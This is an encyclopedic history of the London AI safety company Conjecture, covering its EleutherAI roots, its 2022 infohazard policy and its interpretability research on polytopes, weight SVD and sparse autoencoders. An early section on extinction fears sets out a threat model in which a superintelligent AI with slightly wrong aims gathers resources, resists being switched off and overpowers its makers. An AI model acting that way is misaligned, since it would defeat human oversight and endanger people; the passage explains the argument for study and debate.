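# Conjecture, the London AI safety company, from interpretability research to campaigning against the AI race (2022–2026)

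## EleutherAI and the founding of Conjecture, 2020 to April 2022

Conjecture was an AI safety company in London. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022, with money from venture capitalists, to work on keeping very powerful AI under human control. The company began with research into the inner workings of neural networks, moved in 2023 to its own design programme, called cognitive emulation, and campaigned more and more openly against the race to build stronger AI. In March 2026 Leahy, the chief executive, announced that the project was coming to an end and joined the campaign group ControlAI.

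### Language models, alignment and the fear of extinction

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. After billions of these corrections, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, which also lets it answer questions, translate and write computer code.

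In 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which smaller models could barely do. It differed from earlier models mostly in size. Researchers had already found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's errors fall as parameters, data and computing power grow. People who accept the scaling hypothesis expect that making similar models larger will keep producing new abilities, perhaps as far as artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

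Engineers shape an LLM's behaviour by choosing what to reward in training, rather than writing it line by line. Training produces whatever set of parameters scores well, and engineers can't tell from these what the model will do in a situation that training never covered. This gives rise to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, separated out a smaller problem, control, which means knowing what a system can and cannot do and having it do exactly what people tell it. Leahy used "alignment" in a stricter sense, to mean a system that wants what you want, and thought nobody had a solution to that.

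The fear of extinction comes from imagining the same problem in a much more capable machine. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field, and training leaves it with an aim slightly different from the one its makers intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down, so even without malice the system would have reason to gather resources and resist being turned off. If it were better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, they would fail to stop it. Engineers normally make a dangerous technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but the first large failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to fix it.

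Sceptics dispute every step of this argument. They question whether training produces lasting aims at all, whether intelligence converts so easily into power over the physical world, and whether problems would arise too quickly to correct. Still, in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

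### EleutherAI, the volunteers who copied GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3 but did not release the model, and sold access to it instead. In the summer of 2020 some enthusiasts on a Discord chat server began to joke about building their own, and then became serious about it. On 7 July Leahy, Black and Leo Gao started a separate server for the project. They named it LibreAI, and later that month renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

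As a student in 2019, Leahy had tried to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. His copy was much weaker than the original, and other researchers talked him out of releasing the full version straight away. But the attempt left him with generous access to TPUs, the AI chips that Google lends to researchers, and these became the new group's first supply of computing power. Looking back after a year, EleutherAI (2021) admitted that its members had not expected to get very far and had little else to do during the pandemic.

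OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI's volunteers assembled their own, the Pile. At the start of January 2021 they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which would supply graphics processors for a model on the scale of GPT-3. The deal involved no payment. In return, the group would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the parameters for anyone to use.

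| Release | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training text) | 31 December 2020 | 886 gigabytes |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J-6B | 9 June 2021 | 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 10 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters |

Members had left the GPT-Neo models on their hard drives for months because they thought of them as practice, and the public interest surprised everyone. GPT-J-6B performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. A worldwide chip shortage delayed GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI stopped training in late January 2022, after 400 billion tokens. According to Stella Biderman, a leading member who later ran the organisation, three of the group's models were each the largest open-source language model in the world when they came out. The last was still less than an eighth the size of GPT-3, and the group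 never released a full-sized copy.

EleutherAI's way of working was as unusual as its models. Members did their research in public channels. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) wrote in *EleutherAI* that anyone in the world could watch and contribute at every stage. The company that two of the founders set up next was very different.

### The case for giving the models away

EleutherAI's members knew the obvious objection that people who fear powerful AI should not be handing it out. *Why Release a Large Language Model*, their fullest answer, argues that safety researchers need the model itself and not just paid access to it, because nobody can study the inside of a network without its parameters, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. It also argues that since GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed, models of that size were safe enough to study, and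 that researchers should study them before later models became dangerous.

The members also thought that holding back would achieve very little. They estimated that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done once OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that a simple method worked if you spent enough on it. Other well-funded groups were already repeating it, and OpenAI itself put its lead at about six months at best. The members also guessed that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would cause nearly all the harm, and they saw no way to keep the technology from them. They called language models a "Photoshop for text" and said society would have to learn to cope with floods of machine-written propaganda, as it had with doctored pictures. Leahy told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that the group's biggest influence would be to let academics and others with few resources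 study models otherwise available only inside industry laboratories.

These arguments are somewhat in tension. If anyone with money can build such a model, releasing one makes little difference to the rich, and nearly all of its effect falls on people without money. Those include the graduate students the members wanted to reach, but also careless start-ups and small-time abusers. The arguments therefore depend a good deal on a guess about who does the damage, and the members offered no data for it. They did say they would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3. They left everything between those sizes to judgement.

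Critics replied that open models help people build stronger and more widely used AI, whatever the releasing group intended. There was evidence for both views. Researchers used GPT-J to work out where a language model stores facts and how to edit them, which is the kind of study EleutherAI had hoped for. Many start-ups also built on the releases, and EleutherAI says its community seeded or contributed to projects including the image generator Stable Diffusion. EleutherAI's members called safety a primary motive from the beginning, but they produced little safety research at first. After a year, their only contribution to the alignment field was one post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the subject.

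### From the collective to a company

Leahy and Black wanted to work on alignment full time, with their own staff and research programme. According to *Our Story*, the history on Conjecture's website, early discussions of the risk took place at EleutherAI, and the founders set out to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. The third founder, Gabriel Alfour, came from outside EleutherAI. He had run Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos, so he had more experience of managing a company than the other two.

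The founders said they had not joined an existing organisation because their research plans were too different, and they could not expect another laboratory to give them a team to pursue their ideas about GPT. They also wanted to train their own models so that they could compare models of several sizes and follow how a model changes during training.

Most of the first employees were also EleutherAI alumni. The best-known recruit from outside was Adam Shimi, an independent alignment researcher, who was to oversee visiting researchers and an incubator for new ones. Leahy later remembered seven people in a tiny coworking space in central London, but the company's November retrospective (Conjecture, 2022) lists three founders and five early employees. EleutherAI carried on without them as a separate organisation. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023, with Leahy on the board, according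 to EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*.

Accounts date Conjecture's founding to late 2021, March 2022 or April 2022. A team of about four was already at work in late 2021, and in April 2022 the founders said the project had been "in the making" for close to a year and that they had discussed it with many researchers and funders. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a commercial copy of the company register, gives 9 March 2022 as the date of incorporation. The founders announced the company publicly on 8 April. March 2022 is the best founding date because the register and the company's own histories agree on it.

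### What the founders promised in April 2022

In its announcement, Conjecture (2022) described itself as a start-up that "aims to scale alignment research". It was for-profit and backed by venture capital, and its founders kept full control. They assumed short timelines, meaning AGI might be only a few years off, and Leahy thought even a 30 percent chance of AGI within five years was enough to plan around. They accepted the scaling hypothesis and expected the first AGI to come from modern machine learning. They therefore thought they should study the alignment of systems like those that already existed, known as prosaic alignment, while still treating superintelligence as the real problem.

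The research plan had three parts:

- **New ways of thinking about language models.** The founders proposed to treat a model like GPT-3 as a simulator, which can produce many different characters and texts, and not as an agent with a goal of its own. They hoped this would bring up other questions about alignment and help predict how larger models would behave.
- **Mechanistic interpretability that works on large models.** This is research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Much of it then consisted of tracing small circuits by hand. Conjecture wanted methods that would still work at many billions of parameters, such as training one language model to label the neurons of another.
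- **The history and philosophy of alignment.** The plan was to map the field's competing approaches, translate between them and recover ideas that researchers had dropped too early.

The range of work was deliberately wide for eight people. If nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, and there may not be time to try them one after another, it makes sense to try several different ones at once. The founders compared themselves to Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit, and to Anthropic, an AI company that also worked on interpretability, but they meant to do more conceptual work than either.

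Conjecture took questions from Alignment Forum readers on 9 and 10 April. It said that in five years it wanted to be able to use a billion dollars to set up many teams of three to ten people, each working on its own research bet, and to do so repeatedly. It expected to run short of talent before money. Nobody in the discussion seems to have pointed out that this capacity might come too late if AGI arrived within five years. The plan makes most sense if the founders also put considerable weight on somewhat longer timelines, or expected the early bets to produce useful results on their own.

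The sharpest question came from a reader who asked how a new AGI company could avoid speeding up the AI race. Conjecture's website described the company as "an artificial general intelligence company dedicated to making AGI safe", wording the founders called overzealous and promised to change. They said they did not aim to speed up AGI, but had no concrete way to prove this to other companies beyond saying so and acting accordingly. They also acknowledged that researchers they had consulted had worried about the profit motive and the founders' past at EleutherAI. The research plan gave some grounds for concern about speeding up the race, because Conjecture intended to train models close to the state of the art for experiments and products, while promising not to push the frontier forward.

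Another reader asked what would keep the company honest if it built an aligned AGI first. Leahy replied that people have no reliable way to guarantee their good intentions to one another. He pointed to his record and pledged to stay in control of Conjecture. The answer is candid, though it relies on outsiders trusting him.

Conjecture also planned to keep its research private by default. One reader asked why, since EleutherAI seemed to do the opposite. The founders answered that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, and that they still thought its releases had been right. They said Conjecture would decide case by case whether to release models. When someone asked whether interpretability tools built for language models would carry over to more general systems, they said yes, but would not explain why until they had checked internally that the explanation was safe to publish.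 A reader later asked what the check had found and got no reply in the thread.

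## The infohazard policy of 2022

In July 2022, four months after its founding, Conjecture published its rules for keeping its research secret. This looked like a reversal, because Leahy and Black had spent nearly two years giving language models away. Leahy defended both practices with the same idea, which he set out in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a question thread Adam Shimi had opened in April. He still held that EleutherAI's copies had added little to what OpenAI had already given away. But publishing a new discovery about how to make models stronger could do real damage, because no one else knows it yet.

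### Why safety research can be risky to publish

An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined the concept broadly in *Information Hazards*, including both information that does harm directly and information that helps someone else do harm. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that could bring AGI closer by making AI systems more capable, so it excludes facts that would merely embarrass the company.

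Research meant to make AI safe can produce such information. Someone who works out what each part of a network does may also notice which parts waste computing power. Leahy thought some interpretability work was almost guaranteed to produce results like this, and gave more efficient training as the obvious example. The founders also believed that poor alignment was one of the main limits on what people could do with existing models. If so, even modest progress in getting a model to do what its user wants would make it more useful, and give companies more reason to build bigger ones.

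Publication is also irreversible. In the discussion under its founding announcement, Conjecture explained that EleutherAI had struggled to handle sensitive findings because its members worked in public channels, where an idea became public as soon as someone typed it. The founders wanted to decide whether to release each finding, not to publish as little as possible, and secrecy by default gave them time to decide.

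Conjecture had a separate argument for keeping secrets from its own employees. If each person who knows the company's secrets has a 99 percent chance of keeping all of them, the chance that 30 such people all do so is about 74 percent (0.99^30). At 95 percent reliability it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. For a group of five, the corresponding chances are 95, 77 and 59 percent. The calculation makes the rough assumption that people leak independently, but it shows why a company of 30 that tells everybody everything should expect a leak.

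### Who could know what

Conjecture published the policy on 29 July, after taking comments from outside researchers, who disagreed about parts of it. The company said it made the policy public so that others could hold it accountable and suggest improvements, and because it hoped organisations with similar rules would find it easier to talk to one another.

The rules required employees, interns and collaborators to protect any code, technique or specific theory that would let people train networks faster. They also had to hide Conjecture's use of, or even interest in, a training technique already in the scientific literature, because the company's interest might draw attention to it. Every project belonged to one of three levels.

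| Level | Who may know | How someone new is let in | How it moves towards publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | A member proposes the person, the others can object, and the coordinator has the last word | All members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Listed groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | The person must belong to a listed group; the member who tells them explains the rules and informs colleagues | All members agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
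| Public | Anyone | No restriction, though staff should use discretion | Nobody can take it back |

Each secret or private project had an access document that listed the people or groups who knew about it and anything they could discuss more freely. Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects and code repositories, because a few large secrets are easier to track than many small ones. Staff could tell colleagues that they worked on something secret, but nothing more. Ideally, people with no need to know would not learn how many secret projects there were.

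One person, the infohazard coordinator, knew about all of them. Leahy held the role, with Alfour, Black and Shimi next in line. The founders thought that whoever ran the company needed to know everything it was working on and everything it was deliberately leaving alone.

### One finding, from discovery to publication

In a hypothetical case, an interpretability researcher on a public project tracks how the layers of a small language model change during training, and notices that half of them barely change after the first few days. If she stops updating those layers, training costs a third less and the finished model is just as good. Her work to understand the model has therefore also produced a cheaper way to build one.

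Conjecture advised staff to treat a doubtful idea as hazardous until they had checked with the project lead. For example, a researcher who found a training trick while working on a public project wouldn't discuss it casually. She would take it to her lead, who would bring in Leahy. They would work out what the finding covered, where it was already written down, who knew about it and who ought to, and then propose a level of secrecy. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret, and if an employee asked for secrecy, Leahy had to justify refusing. They would therefore make the training trick a separate, secret project and leave the original one public. Her notes would move to a restricted folder, and a colleague who had already seen a graph of the finding would go on the access list, marked as someone who knew about it but wasn't working on it.

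From then on she discusses the trick in person where possible, because written messages leave copies. Conjecture warned its staff that Google Docs keeps deleted text in its version history. It also asked them not to confide in romantic partners, because colleagues would then have to wonder about each other's partners.

At a conference, a researcher from another organisation might ask a Conjecture employee what she is working on, and she would describe her public project. If he asked directly whether Conjecture was hiding anything, she should say that it had an infohazard policy and explain why. The advice attached to the policy differed slightly, recommending that staff usually avoid implying that secrets existed. If he then described an idea very like her undisclosed one, she could listen but not share anything in return, even if they were unlikely to meet again. Conjecture accepted that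 its procedure would miss such chances to exchange ideas, and considered the delay a benefit.

Some months later she wants to publish the observation that many layers settle early, because other interpretability researchers could use it. She needs to protect only the saving. The members of the secret project can agree in writing to "whitelist" the observation, which changes that part from secret to private. She then needs the consent of every member and a strong majority of the outside reviewers to post it on the Alignment Forum. Conjecture named the well-known alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as possible reviewers, but it was still asking people when it published the policy.

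This may not work, because a good engineer who reads that half the layers settle early will probably think of freezing them. The researcher may therefore have to publish the whole finding or none of it. Reviewers also need to know enough to see that connection, so checking whether a finding is safe to release shares it with a few more people.

An employee who accidentally revealed a secret had to tell their lead and Leahy before going back to the person who heard it, and the three would decide together what to say. Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes, particularly in the first months, because it wanted staff to report them quickly. It would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, and it asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements to that effect. Leahy alone would judge whether a leak was deliberate, but everyone who knew the secret could see how he decided.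 If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge the case, possibly with outside help.

These rules control who hears about a finding but not what Conjecture does with it, so the company can still use the cheaper method itself. This is a significant gap for a start-up that intended to train models close to the state of the art and sell products, because keeping a better training method secret protects a commercial advantage just as well as it protects the public.

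### Objections from outside, and Conjecture's answers

The most basic complaint was that outsiders can't judge work they can't see. Ben Pace, who helps to run the LessWrong forum, had advised Conjecture to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. He repeated this advice in a comment on the company's November 2022 retrospective, where he also called the infohazard policy thoughtful and said he was glad that so much work had come out. In the retrospective, Conjecture promised to publish faster and to accept that some results would be rough, but made an exception for infohazards. Publishing faster helps outsiders judge ordinary research, but doesn't help a funder or job applicant assess the secret work. The same problem arose in 2023, when the company withheld technical details of cognitive emulation and critics complained about how little solid work it had published.

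Secrecy is also hard on researchers' careers. Daniel Paleka, a reader of the April thread, pointed out that academics who care about their publication record have reason to avoid a partner that discloses nothing by default. Leahy had already said that Conjecture did not care much about formal publications or citations. That attitude is riskier for a junior employee than for the company, because the employee may spend a year on a secret project and have nothing to show the next employer.

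Conjecture took the emotional strain of secrecy seriously. Most of its employees were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues, and colleagues talk a lot about work. The company considered giving everyone at least one project that wasn't secret, or letting employees tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret but not the details, though it guaranteed neither. It also wrote that it should lean towards not employing people who find it hard to keep secrets.

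Non-disclosure also reduces feedback. The AI safety researcher Ethan Perez worried in the April thread that splitting the field into many organisations already made it harder for alignment researchers to talk to one another, and that non-disclosure would make this worse. Conjecture largely agreed that this was a drawback. By its own estimate, 99 percent of ideas solve nothing themselves but help other people think, so they have no value unless somebody shares them. It replied that two organisations with similar rules could speak more freely, because each would know what the other would pass on. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on other organisations adopting the rules.

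Readers also had more practical doubts about the policy. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, expected outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and suggested getting them to promise an answer within a month. The commenter also thought Leahy would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew everything he knew, and recommended telling a second person all the secrets. Another reader noticed that the unanimity rule makes a secret harder to release the more people know it, even though widely known secrets seem the least worth guarding. A further complaint was that the policy described a procedure but gave hardly any criteria for what counted as dangerous. Apart from a short list of examples, it left that judgement to project leads and Leahy.

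### Imitators and effects

By November 2022, many people and organisations had told Conjecture that they supported the policy. Conjecture reported that none had publicly committed to a similar policy, and that it knew of only one that had adopted such a policy privately. Meanwhile, other companies kept releasing more capable models.

Little seems to have changed afterwards. The likeliest imitator is Orthogonal, an alignment organisation that linked to Conjecture's policy in its launch post of April 2023. Anthropic has described weighing each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, with a formal infohazard review for difficult cases, but it has not published a comparably detailed procedure. Conjecture mainly added a detailed public rulebook to an idea older than the company. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has worked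 on alignment since the 2000s, had kept its research private by default since 2018.

The policy did not stop Conjecture from publishing interpretability results, theoretical essays and several shorter reports in its first eight months. It is much harder to establish how the rules worked internally. Conjecture planned to review them every quarter, and in the forum version it promised to write better guidelines for choosing a level after some months of trial. The website version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), omits that promise and the names of the possible reviewers, although it still refers to a list of trusted sources "above". Outsiders therefore can't tell who ended up on the list or whether Conjecture ever used it.

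One commenter asked for a progress report after six months, and noted the irony that Conjecture might be unable to give one without leaking something. The November retrospective covered only whether others had adopted the policy. Conjecture has published no count of its secret projects, the findings it held back or the leaks it dealt with. If its researchers had found a way to halve the cost of training and kept quiet about it, the public record would look the same as if they had found nothing. Even the people on the access lists couldn't measure how much good their silence did, because they couldn't know how soon another laboratory would have made the same discovery.

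## Interpretability research, 2022 to 2023

Conjecture published three substantial pieces of interpretability research between September and December 2022. In all three, its researchers were looking for the right way to divide a neural network into parts, because the obvious parts, single neurons, often make little sense on their own. The last piece used sparse autoencoders, a method that the large AI companies spent the next two years scaling up and then began to doubt.

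### Superposition

Each neuron in a layer of a neural network outputs one number. Researchers treat a layer's list of these numbers, called its activations, as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Some neurons respond to only one thing, which makes them easier to interpret, but many respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

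The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything the network represents, such as a car wheel or a French word. On this account, each feature has its own mixture of neurons, which is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap and interfere.

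Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features, A, B and C, in directions 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads each feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. A ReLU, a common function in neural networks, then replaces any negative reading with zero. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network still detects the right features but at half strength. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

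Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once, which is usually the case because most things are absent from any particular picture or sentence. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks in 2022. The standard methods for finding meaningful directions can find at most as many as the space has dimensions, so they cannot find all the features a network stores in superposition.

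### The polytope lens

Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and nine colleagues at Conjecture first posted their polytope work in September 2022. They thought directions were a better unit than neurons for interpreting neural networks, but still not quite right, because a direction's meaning can change with distance along it.

The reason is visible in a very small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons, h1 = relu(x1 − 1) and h2 = relu(x2 − 1), and the output y = h1 + 2·h2. Each neuron switches on when its input passes 1, so the input space has four regions, and in each the network reduces to a single simple formula.

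| Region | Code (h1, h2) | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| x1 > 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 0 | x1 − 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1, x2 > 1 | 0, 1 | 2·x2 − 2 |
| x1 > 1, x2 > 1 | 1, 1 | x1 + 2·x2 − 3 |

At the point (2, 0), only h1 is on, so the formula is x1 − 1 and y = 1. At (2, 3), both neurons are on, so the formula is x1 + 2·x2 − 3 and y = 5. All of these formulas are affine, meaning they multiply the inputs by constants, then add the results and another constant.

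At the point (2, 0.5), the hidden neurons output (1, 0). Multiplying the input by four gives (8, 2), and the hidden neurons output (7, 1). The input still points in the same direction, but the hidden layer's output doesn't, because h2 has switched on. If directions carry the meaning, scaling up the input has changed what the hidden layer represents.

Any network built from ReLUs likewise cuts its input space into regions with flat sides, called polytopes, and is affine within each. This was already known. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same pattern of neuron states form one convex polytope, and the geometric picture goes back to at least 2010. Conjecture's contribution was to ask whether polytopes could help explain what a network has learned.

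A large network has too many polytopes to list, so Black and colleagues labelled each one with a "spline code", a string with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Crossing a boundary flips one digit, so neighbouring polytopes usually apply nearly the same formula. The researchers suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes, and tested this idea on InceptionV1 and OpenAI's GPT-2.

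Conjecture's researchers expected small regions of activation space to have a single meaning even where neurons have several. They ran a clustering algorithm on the activations and found that most clusters had one meaning, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA letters in GPT-2. Clustering the spline codes, which record only whether each neuron is on, gave similar results. This is fairly weak evidence for polytopes in particular, since any reasonably smooth network should respond similarly to very similar inputs. The team also used a standard factorisation method to find 64 directions in a layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, and these largely kept a single meaning across many polytopes. That result supports the simpler view that directions are enough to interpret the network.

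They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured the density of boundaries by dividing the number of digits in which two spline codes differ by the distance between the two points. In the small network above, the codes at (2, 0) and (2, 3) differ in one digit and the points are 3 apart, so the density is 1/3. In InceptionV1, the density was higher between classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It grew in layers closer to the output and was absent in an untrained network.

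The remaining prediction mostly failed. If polytope boundaries mark where a direction stops being valid, scaling up an activation should change the network's answer where boundaries are dense. Scaling did change the answer, in one case from cougar to cheetah. But the boundaries were densest about halfway between zero and the original activation, and many of the changes happened far from zero, where boundaries were sparse. At most, polytopes mark the inner edge of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

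Black and colleagues acknowledged drawbacks to their approach. It relies on directions that hold only locally instead of everywhere, and they had found no way to split a network's polytopes into features that one could understand separately. Many language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, which blurs the boundaries between polytopes, and it was unclear how to handle attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. They wrote that they weren't sure whether the gains justified these drawbacks.

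### Weight matrices as lists of words

In November 2022 Beren Millidge and Black tried the much simpler approach of reading a network's weights directly, without running the model. The weights are the parameters by which a network multiplies its activations. They stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

GPT-2 keeps a running vector for each token, and every block of the network reads from that vector and adds to it. A block contains attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both use large matrices of weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a nineteenth-century technique, rewrites any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

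M = s1·u1·v1ᵀ + s2·u2·v2ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input extends along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a number s, and outputs the result along a direction u. The pieces are ordered from largest s to smallest, so the first few show where the matrix has its largest effects.

These directions are lists of numbers, and GPT-2 also has a vector for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens. A researcher can interpret a direction by taking its dot product with every token's vector and looking at which tokens score highest. For example, using made-up vectors of two numbers, the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives "fire" at (1, 0.5) a score of 1.1, "flame" at (0.9, 0.6) a score of 1.08, and "ice" at (−1, −0.4) a score of −1.04. The researcher would conclude from the top tokens that the direction has to do with fire.

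The real lists were often just as clear. In one attention head of GPT-2 medium, separate directions had lists of words for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. The first direction in a matrix usually had no meaning, and its list contained very common or very rare tokens. When Millidge and Black applied the method to matrices of random numbers, they found no themes.

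They then read the token lists for 960 directions by hand to count how many made sense, taking the top 40 from the input matrix of each of the 24 MLPs. This took about six hours. A direction passed if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its tokens fitted one theme, and they usually rejected doubtful or clearly mixed cases. The share that passed rose steadily towards the later blocks.

Reading every attention head this way would have taken about 100 hours, so the researchers used GPT-3 instead. They prompted it first to identify what the words in a list had in common, then to check the answer. A direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both steps. About 70 to 80 percent of the top 30 directions of the MLPs in three sizes of GPT-2 passed. The rate rose from 40 or 50 percent in early blocks to 80 or 90 percent in late ones.

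These percentages are rough, and the finding that many directions have a readable theme is much more reliable than any exact share. GPT-3 tended to produce themes for meaningless lists, and its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. If one example was about fire, it might give fire as the theme of unrelated lists. Millidge and Black had no correct labels to check GPT-3's against, and they sometimes preferred its labels to their own. When they labeled directions by hand, the smaller ones made less sense than the middle ones, but GPT-3's scores showed no such decline.

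Because M is a sum, the researchers could remove a direction by subtracting its piece. Removing the fire direction made GPT-2 less likely to complete a suitable sentence with "fire", and had a larger effect than removing other directions. Removing the ice direction made "fire" more likely. But removing one direction rarely changed what the model wrote, apparently because several blocks do similar work.

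Readers soon found limits to this use of SVD. It can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions, so it can't fully undo superposition. If two directions have nearly equal singular values, a little noise mixes them together. Another reader noted that applying SVD to a plain table of word counts also produces readable themes, so finding them doesn't prove that a network does anything sophisticated with meaning. Someone else asked how this work fitted with the polytope lens, in which a direction doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. Millidge and Black replied that it didn't really fit, and that they were trying several perspectives to see which was right.

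The method has had a modest influence on later work. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits their observation that SVD often gives readable directions. *Beyond Components*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, uses singular directions to separate different computations inside a single attention head or MLP. *Small Singular Values Matter*, from the same conference, warns against examining only the directions with the largest singular values, because those with the smallest also carry learned information. In 2026, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposed SVD as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that takes less computation because it needs no extra training.

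### Sparse autoencoders

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge addressed superposition directly in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (December 2022). An autoencoder is a network trained to output a copy of its input. A sparse autoencoder copies another network's activations, but has to build the copy from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. If superposition works as researchers suppose, the dictionary should contain the other network's real features after training.

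For an activation vector y, the autoencoder calculates

c = relu(W·y + b), then ŷ = D·c

The columns of D are the dictionary, c records how strongly each entry is active, and ŷ is the copy. Training adjusts W, b and D to make this loss small:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + α·(c1 + c2 + … + cm)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the entries in c and is weighted by α. The researchers fixed the length of every column of D because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking c and lengthening the columns.

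The penalty favors simpler descriptions, as the three overlapping features from earlier show. Because A, B and C cancel when added together, the vector for A alone also equals 1.5·A + 0.5·B + 0.5·C. Both versions reproduce the vector exactly, but the coefficients total 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the first has a smaller penalty.

An autoencoder might find a dictionary that reconstructs its input well but doesn't match the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team tested the method on artificial data. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features and made each data vector by adding about five of them together. Some features appeared more often than others, and some were likely to appear together. The team trained autoencoders on about 15 million of these vectors.

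To score a dictionary, they matched each true feature with the learned entry closest to it in direction and calculated the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average of these cosines is the mean max cosine similarity. If three true features had best matches of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.5, the score would be 0.82. Extra copies of the same feature in the dictionary don't change the score.

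The method worked very well on the artificial data, which slightly surprised the researchers. It recovered almost all the features when the penalty weight α was between about 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary had one to eight times as many entries as there were features. With too small a penalty, the method could copy the data accurately but learn the wrong dictionary, so a low copying error did not show that the dictionary was correct.

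For real networks they needed signs of success that didn't depend on knowing the answer, and they found three on the artificial data:

- **Dead entries.** When the dictionary was larger than necessary, or the penalty too high, some entries never became active.
- **A flat stretch in the loss.** As α increased, the copying error barely changed over the good range and then jumped.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** Separately trained dictionaries resembled each other most when they had found the true features, since there are many ways to be wrong.

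The team then tried their own six-layer, 31-million-parameter language model, trained on the Wikipedia part of the Pile. The results looked quite different. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead entries, which might mean that the model packed more than 100,000 features into 256 dimensions. Dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed, and the loss gave no clear signal. Conjecture called the evidence very weak, but worried that if the estimate was right, finding a large model's features might take more computation than training the model. In that case, it thought researchers might do better to build models without superposition.

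Sharkey later said that the team had probably trained the autoencoders too briefly, and had made good settings harder to find by dividing the penalty by the size of the dictionary. Sharkey also regretted publishing the figure of 100,000, because people took it more seriously than intended. Other researchers had suggested that artificial data with only twice as many features as dimensions was too easy, and Sharkey agreed that this probably explained much of the mismatch.

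*Minor sparse coding update*, a follow-up by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge from early 2023, gave better results. It used artificial data with eight times as many features as dimensions, and a tiny language model whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions. The artificial data and the model now looked much more alike. The team estimated that one layer held between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". In a random sample of 31 features, however, they marked six as definitely or possibly having several meanings.

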